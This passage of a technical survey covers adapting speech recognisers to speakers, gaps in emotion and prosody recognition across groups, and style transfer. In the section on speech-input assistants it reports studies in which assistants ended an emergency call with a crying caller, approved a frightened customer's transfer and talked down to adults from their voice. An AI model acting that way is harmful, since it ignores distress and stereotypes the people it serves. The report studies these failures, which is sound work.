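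*Decoding while Adapting* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which also uses the sound and automatic transcripts of the last three utterances. The table compares both methods on interviews in which clinical investigators assessed older people for Alzheimer's disease. The first two columns cover the final test, and the third also includes the recordings used during development. The last column gives character error rates for similar interviews in Cantonese.

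| Method | Older people | Investigators | All English | Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No individual adaptation | 20.7% | 12.7% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| ECAPA-TDNN vectors | 21.3% | 10.5% | 20.9% | 31.8% |
| MOPSA | 19.1% | 11.2% | 19.6% | 25.8% |
| Audio-text method | 19.7% | 11.2% | 19.8% | 26.0% |
| Prompts fitted to each speaker in advance | 19.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% | 25.7% |

The newer audio-text method did slightly worse than MOPSA, but it changes only the encoder side. A version of MOPSA with the same restriction had error rates of 19.9% in English and 26.6% in Cantonese. Without the earlier transcripts, the audio-text method's error rates rose to 20.2% and 26.8%, so the wording of earlier sentences helped.

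Fitting prompts to each speaker in advance worked about as well as MOPSA but needed 4.13 seconds of computing for each second of speech, compared with 0.27 for MOPSA.

All these gains are small compared with the gain from the earlier fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered Whisper's error rate on the English interviews by 7.6 points, from 28.0% to 20.4%, and MOPSA lowered it by another 0.9 points.

It is unclear whether MOPSA narrows the gap between older people and investigators. In the final test, the older people's error rate fell by 1.6 points and the investigators' by 1.4, so the gap hardly changed, although it narrowed by 0.9 points in the development recordings. Since many of the older people had dementia, the results reflect illness as well as age.

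### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. A single matrix in one layer may have 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or 1,048,576 weights. A low-rank adapter, often called LoRA, leaves this matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow ones:

new W = W + B × A

At rank 8, B has 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,024 columns. Training adjusts 2 × 8 × 1,024 = 16,384 weights, or 1.6% of the original number. With so few weights, the model is less able to memorise a small set of recordings, and a company can store a separate adapter for each group or person in little space. A bottleneck adapter works on the same principle but is a small extra layer between the existing ones.

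Fan, Shankar and Alwan (2024) compared several kinds of fine-tuning in *Benchmarking Children's ASR with Supervised and Self-supervised Speech Foundation Models*. They trained Whisper-small on 133 hours of American schoolchildren talking to a science tutor and tested it on other recordings from the same collection:

| What training changes | Number of weights | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 13.4% |
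| The whole model | 242 million | 9.3% |
| Bottleneck adapters | 1.29 million | 9.3% |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.92 million | 9.6% |
| Prompts at every layer | 0.54 million | 10.2% |
| Prompts at the input only | 0.09 million | 10.4% |

Adapters achieved almost all of the improvement with about half a percent of the weights. Bottleneck adapters also matched full fine-tuning in Whisper large-v3 but did worse in the smallest versions of Whisper.

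Low-rank adapters can be safer than full fine-tuning across age groups. *Exploring Speech Foundation Models for Speaker Diarization Across Lifespan* (Xu, Feng and Narayanan, 2026) compared the two methods at working out who spoke when. After training on all ages together, the low-rank version had an error rate of 11.6% on conversations between people aged 75 to 85, compared with 12.0% for full fine-tuning. On conversations between young children and adults, the rates were 41.9% and 45.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that changing every weight can disrupt what the model learned in pretraining. The study did not measure transcription, so the advantage may not carry over to word error rates.

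### One adapter for all children, or one for each age?

Li (2026) tested adapters in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, using 288 hours of speech from nearly 3,000 children. An adapter shared by all the children cut a recogniser's overall error rate from 23.8% to 12.5%. Adding a separate adapter for each of four age groups reduced it only slightly further, to 12.3%.

The small extra gain seems to come from the age information, because adding a second adapter without that information raised the error rate to 13.1%. The software also did not need a child's age as input. A small network that estimated age from the sound was right 74% of the time, and mixing the adapters for the two most likely age groups also gave an error rate of 12.3%.

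The shared adapter reduced the error rate for children aged 3 and 4 from 58% to about 37%, and for those aged 8 to 11 from 15% to about 8.5%. The difference between these groups shrank by about 15 percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates rose slightly. Part of the improvement must come from learning the task, since the error rate fell from 41.1% to 4.8% for children aged 12 and over, who had recorded only single words.

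Fine-tuning on a group's speech does not always help its members. In the Dutch chatbot test, a Whisper model fine-tuned on older people's speech did worse with older speakers than general models did.

A personal model can fit an unusual voice more closely, but it needs recordings with transcripts. Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, trained one for each of 195 people with speech impairments. With 18 to 20 minutes of speech, 79% of them reached the target accuracy for controlling devices at home, compared with 63% with 3 to 4 minutes. Reading aloud for 20 minutes may be hard for an older person with a frail voice, so the result for shorter recordings matters more.

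### Adapting without transcripts

Few users will transcribe their own speech. The recogniser can instead adapt to its own output while in use, which researchers call test-time adaptation. *SLM-TTA* (2025) gives the two usual objectives. In pseudo-labelling, the software treats the most probable transcript as correct and adjusts the model to make it more probable still. In entropy minimisation, it adjusts the model to spread its probability less widely. For probabilities p, the entropy is:

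H = −Σ p × log p

Two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33.

Both methods can reinforce errors. Suppose a Newcastle speaker says "me life", and the recogniser gives "my life" a probability of 0.6 and "me life" 0.4. Either method will make "my life" even more probable the next time. Adaptation could therefore help least with the speakers who are misrecognised most, or even make them harder to recognise.

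The danger is greater with pseudo-labels. If p is the probability of the leading version, the two methods change the log-odds in its favour with these strengths:

pseudo-labelling: 1 − p

entropy minimisation: p × (1 − p) × log(p / (1 − p))

When the recogniser gives "my life" a probability of 0.6, pseudo-labelling pushes towards it with a strength of 0.40 and entropy minimisation with a strength of 0.10. At a probability of 0.9, the strengths are 0.10 and 0.20. Pseudo-labelling therefore pushes hardest when the leading version is barely ahead, which is when that version is most likely to be wrong.

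Van Dalen and colleagues applied entropy minimisation to the five most probable transcripts of each sentence. They tested it on 100 Common Voice volunteers, using one minute of speech from each. Training with speaker codes reduced the error rate from 24.4% to 22.2%, and adjusting both the speaker code and a low-rank adapter then reduced it to 19.4%. The 20% improvement they report includes both reductions.

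Entropy minimisation did better than pseudo-labelling whichever weights the software adjusted, and most speakers benefited. But the team had added the same type of background noise to all of each person's recordings, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the noise. The results are not broken down by age, gender or accent, so it is unclear whether the method narrows any gap between these groups.

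*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that adapt to a single utterance, so they don't need a minute of earlier speech. It also describes the risk that a model that keeps adapting will collapse, with its outputs becoming less and less varied. Restoring the original weights after each utterance prevents errors from building up, but it also discards what the recogniser has learned about the speaker.

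### Giving the recogniser examples

Some newer speech models can use examples without changing any weights. The user, or the company, supplies a few recordings with correct transcripts, followed by the recording to transcribe. Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* with Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, using up to 12 sentences, or about 50 seconds of speech. These are some of the word error rates:

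| Speakers reading English | No examples | 1 example | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-Arctic, mostly native speakers | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| L2-Arctic, non-native speakers | 6.5% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| – first language Hindi | 4.0% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| – first language Mandarin | 7.4% | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| – first language Vietnamese | 11.3% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| Spanish speakers living in the US | 12.7% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

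A single example often made recognition worse. Roll and colleagues suggest this is because the model first has to infer the format of the task. Korean speakers' error rate rose from 4.2% to about 15% with two, four or five examples, but was 3.9% with twelve.

On average, twelve examples reduced the error rate by 1.2 points, or 19.7%. The figures give little support to Roll and colleagues' conclusion that the method offers a way to fairer recognition. The gap between the first two collections, which use similar sentences, widened from 4.0 to 4.6 points. Most of the improvement for the Spanish speakers came from one person, whose error rate fell from 63.9% to 41.0%. For the other six, the average fell only from about 4.2% to 4.0%.

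The examples can come from another speaker of the same variety. With four to six examples, the error rate was 4.5% when they came from the same speaker and 5.6% when they came from another speaker of the variety. With ten to twelve, the rates were 4.5% and 4.3%, respectively. If this result holds for regional and social varieties, a company could keep a few recordings of consenting Newcastle speakers and use them for other customers from the city.

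Examples could also expose a model to local grammar, since their transcripts might contain "me life" or "I were". Roll and colleagues could not test this because they used only recordings of people reading standard sentences.

Written descriptions seem to help less. Telling the model that the speaker was non-native reduced errors by 0.1 to 0.3 points, even when the speaker was native. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) found no measurable benefit from giving a recogniser written context for oral-history recordings.

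### Lists of expected terms

A user can also give a recogniser a list of words to expect, such as the drugs a clinic prescribes. *TurboBias* (Andrusenko, Bataev and colleagues, 2025) uses such a list like a separate text model, adding its score to the log-probability of each possible transcript. The program gives a bonus for each piece of a word that matches the list, and removes the bonus if the next piece does not fit.

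In an invented example, a doctor dictates "quinapril", a drug for high blood pressure. The recogniser gives "queen April" a probability of 0.60 and "quinapril" 0.10. If "quinapril" is on the list with a total bonus of 2, the bonus in effect multiplies its probability by e², or about 7.4. This makes its score equivalent to 0.74, so the recogniser writes "quinapril".

The same bonus can insert a drug that nobody mentioned. If a patient says "in April", and the recogniser scores this at 0.70 and "quinapril" at 0.12, the bonus raises the drug's score to the equivalent of 0.89 and the recogniser outputs "quinapril". A list also cannot help the recogniser distinguish "hypotension" from "hypertension" if both are on it with the same bonus.

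Andrusenko and colleagues tested a list of 991 terms on 13.5 hours of medical speech. One of their recognisers had the following results when it compared several possible transcripts:

| | Without list | With list |
|---|---|---|
| Listed terms correctly found | 38% | 60% |
| Share of listed terms in the output that were correct | 95% | 89% |
| Overall word error rate | 15.0% | 14.3% |

The terms occurred 4,541 times, so the recogniser found about 1,000 more of them and wrongly inserted about 250 more. For a drug name, a false insertion could be more dangerous than an omission. The researchers had chosen terms the recogniser often missed, so the starting figure was low. These changes barely affected the overall error rate.

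Lists work from the first word and need no recordings of the user. They could include local vocabulary such as "nowt", but short words are risky. Andrusenko and colleagues removed two-letter terms from another of their lists to stop the recogniser inserting them where nobody had said them. A bonus for "aye", which caused many errors in Newcastle, could turn "I" into "aye" throughout a transcript.

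A list may also fail when a speaker's pronunciation is far from what the spelling suggests. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) studied words with unusual pronunciations and found that a recogniser still got 82.8% of them wrong when they were on a list. Adding the recogniser's earlier mistakes as alternative forms of the correct word reduced these errors. This method could also suit a speaker with a strong accent who has corrected a mistake once.

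### What the user has to provide

These methods differ in how much they ask of the user and in whether they can deal with wording:

| Method | Speech needed from the user | From the first sentence? | Grammar and wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency rescaling | The current recording | Yes | No |
| MOPSA | The current utterance | Yes | Partly |
| Adapter for a group | None | Yes | Yes, if the training speech contains them |
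| Personal model | Several minutes, with transcripts | No | Yes, if the user speaks freely |
| Speaker code | About a minute | No | Little |
| Example recordings | None, or up to a minute with transcripts | Yes, once the examples exist | Possibly |
| Term list | None | Yes | Listed words only |

A method that needs a personal profile also has to store it. Each speaker code has 1,024 numbers, and the individually fitted prompts in the Cantonese test had about 5,000 per person. These profiles are small, but they may reveal more than the user expects. Conventional speaker vectors are designed to identify people, so anyone who obtained one could look for the same voice in other recordings. A profile fitted to someone with dementia might also reveal the illness.

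People may refuse to provide recordings for this reason. *Test-Time Adaptation Toward Personalized Speech Enhancement* (Kim and Kim, 2021) mentions this reluctance and describes a way to tailor noise removal to a user without clean recordings of their voice.

Term lists raise a different privacy problem, because they may contain the names of patients or friends. According to *KeyASRBench* (2026), Apple reduced errors on names by 73.6% in a voice-assistant test by searching personal databases for names that sounded similar. On a server that handles many users at once, one person's list must not affect another's transcript. *TurboBias 2.0* (Bataev, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the lists separate. A compiled list usually takes up less than a megabyte, and the server can remove it when the session ends.

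Stored profiles can also cause errors on shared devices. If a grandfather and a six-year-old use the same tablet, the software has to identify the speaker before choosing a profile, and a wrong choice could make recognition worse than it would be without adaptation. MOPSA avoids this problem because it calculates a new prompt for each utterance.

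## Do models read prosody and emotion equally well in everyone?

Models probably don't read prosody and emotion equally well in everyone, although researchers have measured this far less thoroughly than word errors. Emotion recognisers often score differently for men and women, and few of their training datasets include older people. Newer assistants that take speech directly as input often rely on the words and ignore the tone.

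### Measuring how something was said

Listeners hear differences in pitch as ratios, so phoneticians often convert a change from f₁ to f₂ hertz into semitones:

semitones = 12 × log₂(f₂ / f₁)

A rise from 100 to 120 Hz in a man's voice and a rise from 200 to 240 Hz in a woman's are both about 3.2 semitones, although the woman's rise is twice as large in hertz.

Loudness comes from the energy of the waveform, and timing from the length of sounds and pauses. For voice quality, phoneticians use jitter and shimmer, along with the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the regular part of the sound with the noise in it, and H1–H2, the difference in strength between the two lowest harmonics. Gittelson, Leemann and Tomaschek (2021), in *Using Crowd-Sourced Speech Data to Study Socially Constrained Variation in Nonmodal Phonation*, explain that a creaky voice usually lowers both the harmonics-to-noise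 ratio and H1–H2, while a breathy voice lowers the ratio and raises H1–H2.

In English, many questions end with a rise in pitch. An emphasised word is usually longer, louder and higher than its neighbours, and a hesitant speaker may stretch a word or pause. Anger often makes a voice louder, and sadness makes it slower and quieter. Irony has no single sound, so listeners also rely on context. Since most cues have several meanings, a model can misread people who use them in a way that was rare in its training data.

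### Who uses rises, creak and long vowels?

Uptalk is a rise in pitch at the end of a statement. Ritchart and Arvaniti (2014) recorded 12 women and 11 men for *The form and use of uptalk in Southern Californian English*. Women used uptalk twice as often overall, according to Scientific American, but both sexes ended about a sixth of their plain statements with a rise. The difference must therefore come from other uses, such as showing that the speaker has not finished. *Overturning the Myth of Valley Girl Speak* reports that women used a rise for this purpose nearly 60% of the time and men 28%, although Scientific American reports that only women did. Arvaniti has suggested that Midwesterners may hear such speakers as tentative, and a model could make the same mistake.

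Vowel timing differs more clearly between groups. English speakers usually hold the vowel longer in "bead" than in "beat". In *Toward "English" Phonetics*, Tanner, Sonderegger and colleagues (2020) measured the ratio between the two lengths in 30 dialects. The average ratio was between 1.09 and 1.2, but it was 1.35, 1.39 and 1.49 among African American speakers in Rochester, Princeville and Washington. If the vowel in "beat" lasts 100 milliseconds, the one in "bead" lasts about 149 in Washington and 99 in central Scotland. A likely reason is that speakers of African American English often pronounce a final "d" more like a "t", so vowel length has to distinguish the words. A model that treats long vowels as emphasis or hesitation could misread these speakers.

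Creaky voice, or vocal fry, is the low, crackling sound of vocal folds vibrating slowly and irregularly. Popular articles describe it as a growing habit of young American women. Dallaston and Docherty (2020), in *The quantitative prevalence of creaky voice (vocal fry) in varieties of English*, found only ten studies that had measured how common it is. All were small, and they neither confirm nor refute an increase. American studies found more creak in women, while the one British study found more in men. One American study of ten women counted a syllable as creaky if most of its pitch measurements were below 150 Hz, a rule that would also classify most men's ordinary speech as creaky.

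Larger and newer studies cast more doubt on the popular view:

- **Britain.** Gittelson and colleagues analysed smartphone recordings of 2,564 people and found signs of more creak in men. Better-educated speakers had slightly less regular voices, but their H1–H2 was no different, so the link with education may not involve creak.
- **Sydney.** Teenage girls now creak more than girls did in 1989 and about as much as boys, according to Downes (2025), in *Myth busted*.
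- **Canada.** Brown, in *Disentangling acoustic and social biases in creaky voice perception*, played listeners the same voices at different pitches with a man's or a woman's face. Their ratings depended on real creak and low pitch, and hardly at all on the face.

Listeners may still judge creak (vocal fry) more harshly in women. MPR News' *Study* (2014) describes an experiment in which 800 people rated seven women and seven men who thanked an employer in their normal voice and with creak. Listeners rated the women less favorably as job candidates when they creaked. But the speakers creaked deliberately for the recording, which may have sounded less natural than habitual creak.

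### How emotion recognisers learn

An emotion recogniser usually starts from a pretrained encoder such as HuBERT or its relative WavLM. It combines the encoder's layers, with weights c that it learns in training:

features = c₁ × layer 1 + c₂ × layer 2 + … + cₙ × layer n

It averages these features over the recording, and a small network then chooses an emotion. The training examples come from actors or from spontaneous speech. Researchers know which emotion an actor was trying to convey, but acted anger may be more obvious than anger in a real complaint. For spontaneous speech, annotators listen and choose a label. If three of five hear anger and two hear nothing unusual, the majority label is "angry", and the training data doesn't record the disagreement unless researchers keep all the votes.

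Lin and colleagues list these subjective labels as a source of bias. In an invented example, two groups each supply 100 calm recordings, and annotators label 5 from the first group and 20 from the second as angry. A model that reproduces every label scores 100% for both groups, but it mislabels calm recordings as angry four times as often in the second group.

Researchers can't separate the model's errors from the annotators' bias without another reference, such as the speakers' own reports of what they felt or the emotion an actor intended. They could also ask annotators from the speakers' community to label the same recordings. If these annotators disagree with the original ones mainly about one group of speakers, the labels account for some of the model's apparent errors on that group.

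### Gaps by gender, language and age

*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five speech models identify seven emotions in English, German and Japanese television dialogue. The table shows accuracy from speech alone and the difference in accuracy between women and men, in percentage points. The differences are absolute values, so they do not show which group the models read more accurately.

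| Model | English | Gap | German | Gap | Japanese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-Mini | 38.8% | 7.9 | 45.7% | 4.2 | 49.2% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 49.1% | 5.9 | 44.5% | 3.0 | 40.1% | 2.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 54.8% | 5.6 | 38.4% | 2.1 | 26.7% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 44.3% | 1.8 | 28.2% | 3.3 | 27.5% | 7.2 |
| Ultravox | 32.5% | 0.5 | 25.6% | 0.4 | 17.8% | 1.8 |

The English and Japanese tests each had 501 lines from women and 459 from men, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points. Only the gaps of 7.9 and 7.2 exceed it, and the true margin is wider if a few actors spoke most of the lines. The differences between languages are larger, but the German and Japanese lines kept the emotion labels of the English dialogue, so some of the apparent errors could be lines that the German or Japanese speaker delivered differently.

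Pang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio with a penalty for the largest gender gap in any language. A heavy fixed penalty reduced the average of four gap measures from 5.0 to 2.5 points, but accuracy fell from 46.1% to 28.8%. A penalty that changed during training raised accuracy to 54.3% but reduced the average gap only to 4.3 points.

An overall score can hide opposite gaps for different emotions. In *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), which compared emotion recognisers across collections, one method scored higher for women on neutral and happy speech and higher for men on anger and sadness. Averaged over the four emotions, men and women differed by only 0.6 points. *CO-VADA* (2025) uses a measure that avoids this cancelling. For two groups, it is:

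gap = √(average over emotions of (women's recognition rate − men's recognition rate)²)

The same calculation on the four pairs of scores gives a gap of 3.6 points.

There is less evidence on age because few datasets include older people. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a count that found speakers aged 65 or over in only 5 of 92 datasets. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues compared adults and older people in English, Mandarin and Cantonese (*Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition*, 2023). They concluded that different ages and languages need different speech features, but that adding training data from other groups still helped.

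Voice quality could cause similar problems for African American speakers. *Sounding Black or White* cites earlier findings that they tend to have more jitter and shimmer than speakers of mainstream American English. If a recogniser has learned to associate this roughness with anger or distress, it may wrongly label their speech as angry or distressed.

### Associations in pretrained models

A pretrained encoder may already associate some voices with pleasant or unpleasant emotions. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) describes a test for this. For each recording w, researchers measure how much closer its features are to positive emotional speech than to negative:

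s(w) = average similarity to positive speech − average similarity to negative speech

They then compare two groups of speakers, X and Y:

d = (average s for X − average s for Y) / standard deviation of s

A d above 0.2 counts as a small bias, above 0.5 as medium and above 0.8 as large. Lin and colleagues report that pretrained speech models can amplify social associations with gender, age and nationality. Part of d may come from acoustics, since one group's ordinary pitch may be closer to that of happy speech.

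The association may also not affect the finished emotion recogniser, which can give little weight to the layers that contain it. *Emo-bias* (2024) therefore repeats the test using the layer weights learned by trained recognisers.

### Do speech-input models use tone?

A language model that takes speech directly could use the tone of voice that a transcript leaves out. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) tested four such models on 104 sentences with angry, happy, sad or neutral wording. Three synthesisers spoke each sentence in all four tones, and the models were told to ignore the words.

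Their answers followed the words anyway. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the answers scored 0.65 with the wording and 0.08 with the tone. A recogniser trained only on sound identified the intended tone about half the time, so the recordings did contain usable cues.

Models differ in how much they ignore tone. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested models on seven speaking styles, where random guessing would score 14.3%. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 53.7%, Chroma 22.6% and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%. Chroma labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in every style, including laughter.

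*Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports a more favourable result. When a question named the wrong emotion, a model still gave the emotion in the recording in 17 of 27 cases. But the conflict was between the question and the recording, so the spoken words may have helped the model answer correctly.

Commercial assistants can recognise a tone and still not act on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni in three simulated calls. All four ended an emergency callback when a crying caller insisted that everything was fine, and all four signed up a volunteer who agreed sarcastically. They approved a bank transfer from a frightened customer in 19 of 20 runs. When asked directly, all except Qwen3.5 Omni Flash reliably identified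 the distress, fear or sarcasm.

Telling the models not to rely on words alone when the tone suggested pressure helped with the transfer. Gemini then referred the frightened customer to other staff in all five runs, and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash did so in two. A similar instruction kept the emergency call open in only one of 20 runs. The test used one synthetic opening clip for each delivery, so it shows the failure is repeatable but not how often it would happen with real callers. It also did not compare tone recognition across groups of speakers.

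Wording also influenced the assistants' guesses about age. Four mature voices read lines written for a small child, and the assistants were told to judge by the voice. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, while Gemini gave an adult age in 19.

### When an answer changes with the speaker

In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,370 recordings in which men and women of similar age and accent said the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", better described the speaker. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of choosing the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When names in a text indicated gender instead, the ratio was about 1.3.

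Three of the models showed no significant bias. Models that identified gender poorly generally had little bias, so they may appear fair because they can't detect the difference. Forcing the models to choose may also exaggerate the problem, since an assistant could normally decline to guess somebody's job from their voice.

Such stereotypes also have sources other than the voice. In *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025), models still gave male-oriented answers after software made the voices gender-neutral. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) found that stereotyped content changed which gender five models assigned to the same voice, in all three languages tested.

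Some changes are useful, such as giving a child a simpler explanation. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, count a change as proper only if the user asked for it. They tested eight models with synthetic voices and found that, when asked to match their style to the speaker, the models mostly answered everyone as if speaking to a child. Compared with text input that gave no age, speech made suitable answers 61.1 points more common for children but 47.2 points less common for adults.

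In a separate test, the models chose between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations, and a balanced model would choose each 50% of the time. Qwen3-Omni correctly classified 88.1% of older speakers but chose the stereotyped continuation for them only 53.1% of the time. When the prompt also stated their age, it chose the stereotyped continuation 85.3% of the time. Testing with voice alone would have missed most of this bias.

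The rule of waiting for a request suits adults, but it is probably too strict for young children, who may not know that they can ask for a simpler answer. Talking to an older person like a child is a worse error than giving a child too hard an explanation, because the older person may feel insulted, while the child can ask a follow-up question. Assistants can avoid much of the guesswork by responding to what a person does, for example by slowing down when someone asks them to repeat something.

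### Can anyone read emotion from a voice?

Some critics say no system can reliably recognize emotion from speech, because people express the same feeling differently and different feelings can sound alike. Someone may speak loudly and fast because they are angry, excited or in a noisy room. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, called sad speech "sleepy", which fits the speech's slow pace and low energy. The EU restricts emotion recognition at work partly because of concerns about its scientific basis.

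Supporters can reply that listeners do much better than chance. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, people choosing from four emotions identified the right one in 70.8% of the original human recordings. All five listeners in Bartelds and colleagues' study recognised the crying, frightened and sarcastic clips, although in 4 of 15 judgements of the neutral clips they heard those qualities too.

But the speech in these studies, whether human or synthetic, was produced to make an emotion audible. The results show that a voice can communicate an emotion, but not that a listener can tell what somebody feels when they are hiding it or not expressing it. The objection is therefore strong against software that scores employees' moods, and much weaker against an emergency line that detects crying and asks another question before hanging up.

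## Can style transfer carry prosody and emotion from one group to another?

Style transfer can carry pitch movement from one speaker to another, and it carries acted emotion fairly well. Detailed timing usually transfers only when both speakers say the same sentence. Style transfer cannot carry over what a tone means within a social group. Converted emotional speech improves emotion recognition slightly, mainly when labelled recordings are scarce. Few of these experiments measured gaps between groups, and those that did focused mainly on gender.

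### Separating words, voice and manner

A style-transfer system takes the words from a text or a recording, the voice from one speaker and the manner of speaking from another. Google published two such systems in 2018, and later systems built on them.

Skerry-Ryan, Battenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards End-to-End Prosody Transfer for Expressive Speech Synthesis with Tacotron*, define prosody by subtraction, as whatever still varies in speech after accounting for the speech sounds, the speaker and the recording conditions. Their synthesiser receives the text and the speaker's identity directly. A separate network, the reference encoder, compresses a recording into 128 numbers:

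output = synthesiser(text, speaker, reference encoder(recording))

During training, the encoder receives the same recording that the synthesiser has to reproduce. The synthesiser already has the text and the speaker's identity, so the encoder only needs to supply what is missing, such as rhythm and melody. If the encoder could output enough numbers, it could copy the whole recording, so engineers limit how many it outputs, a restriction called a bottleneck. A wider bottleneck reproduces the prosody more exactly but probably also carries over more of the original speaker's characteristics.

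After training, a user can supply another person's recording to set the manner of speaking. In a test with 44 speakers, this reduced the share of moments with the wrong pitch or voicing from 64.2% to 37.1%. But the test counted a pitch as wrong if it was more than 20% away from the original, so a woman's voice scored better if it copied a man's actual pitch. The system tended to do this, and the women sounded as if they were imitating someone with a deeper voice. A program trained to identify the speakers attributed 61% of the output to the person who supplied the manner and only 21% to the intended speaker. When the program received less information about pitch, the figures were 41% and 32%. The researchers thought the output sounded much more like the intended speaker.

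Wang, Stanton and colleagues (2018), in *Style Tokens*, added a set of typical manners, or tokens, that the system learns without labels. It describes each recording as a mixture of them:

style = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + w₁₀T₁₀

When the system learned from one woman reading audiobooks, some tokens controlled speed, pitch or liveliness. When it learned from 68 hours of talks by about 439 people, the tokens represented different speakers instead, because the system had no speaker labels and could store information about the voice only in the tokens. A simple classifier could identify which of 431 speakers was talking from the style numbers 75.0% of the time, compared with 73.4% for vectors designed to identify speakers. In a sample of 14 speakers, a straight boundary separated the women from the men.

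### Why age and gender leak into style

No method is guaranteed to separate voice from manner using only unlabelled recordings. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any data produced by two or more independent factors.

A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent numbers describe each recording, v for the voice and m for the manner, and both follow the same normal distribution centred on zero. Now define two new numbers:

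a = (v + m) / √2

b = (v − m) / √2

The variables a and b are also independent and follow the same distribution as v and m. A model that uses a and b can therefore describe the recordings exactly as well as one that uses v and m, and it is impossible to tell from the recordings which description is right. But changing a alters both the voice and the manner.

The proof does not rule out success in practice, because engineers can build in assumptions, for example that a voice stays the same throughout a recording while the manner changes. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of images, but did not test speech. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably pick out the good models without labels.

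Labels may not help if the traits occur together. *SelfTTS* (2026) gives the example of a collection in which only one speaker is expressive. The emotion labels then also identify that speaker, so ordinary adversarial training cannot separate the speaker's identity from the emotion. The same applies to groups. If every older person in a collection speaks slowly and every younger one quickly, a model cannot tell slowness from age, and making a young voice "calm" might also make it sound old. The collection would need some slow young speakers and some fast older ones.

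### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Many current systems take the voice from one recording and the manner of speaking from another. *FC-TTS* (2026) does this and also follows changes of style within a sentence. *Emotional Text-To-Speech Based on Mutual-Information-Guided Emotion-Timbre Disentanglement* (2025) explains that summarising a whole recording as a single representation can lose such detail. Its model instead predicts the emotion for each speech sound, and training penalises any information shared between the representations of emotion and voice.

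Training such a system directly would require recordings of one person speaking in another's manner, which hardly exist. *E3-System* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) creates them by voice conversion. It takes two recordings in which the same person speaks in a similar manner but says different things. It uses one as the example of the manner, converts the other to the target voice, and trains the synthesiser to produce the result.

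Listeners used a five-point scale to rate how well the manner matched. The system scored 4.08, compared with 3.61 when adversarial training replaced the converted recordings. Three other systems scored between 3.90 and 4.00, too close to 4.08 for a reliable ranking.

Users can also describe the manner of speaking in words. Huang and colleagues' system looks up a recording that fits the description, because the same description can otherwise produce different results each time. This scored 3.97, almost as high as choosing a recording directly. Descriptions still often fail to produce the intended manner. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a win rate of 44.8% in human comparisons of how well systems followed instructions, up from 30.9% for the previous version.

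Some tests treat age and gender as part of the style. *FlexiVoice* (2026) uses a benchmark whose descriptions can specify age, gender and accent as well as emotion and tone. A request for "a cheerful old woman" doesn't specify exactly how she should sound, so the model may produce a stereotype.

The choice of training recordings can also introduce bias. Huang and colleagues collected 1,012 hours of emotional speech from 5,681 people. Their software kept a recording only if emotion recognisers identified its emotion with high confidence and the words matched the tone. This probably removes most sarcasm, and it may remove people whose emotions the recognisers identify poorly. The team reports no results by age or gender.

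### Pitch and timing

Skerry-Ryan and colleagues recommended measuring pitch relative to the speaker. One way is to count the semitones above or below the speaker's typical pitch. If a woman's voice rises from its typical 200 Hz to 240 Hz, and a man's from its typical 110 Hz to 132 Hz, both rise by about 3.2 semitones.

When a woman's pitch rises from 200 to 240 Hz, a rise of 3.2 semitones, software can give a man speaking at 110 Hz the same rise by multiplying his pitch by 1.2, which takes it to 132 Hz. Adding her 40 Hz would take his pitch to 150 Hz, an exaggerated rise of 5.4 semitones, and copying her pitch would take it to 240 Hz.

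This speaker normalisation needs a good estimate of a person's typical pitch. If the only recording of the man is an angry one with an average of 150 Hz, the software will treat 150 Hz as typical, and the normalised pitch won't show that his voice is raised. Engineers can also divide by how much a speaker's pitch usually varies. That makes lively and flat voices comparable, but a flat voice may be a sign of sadness.

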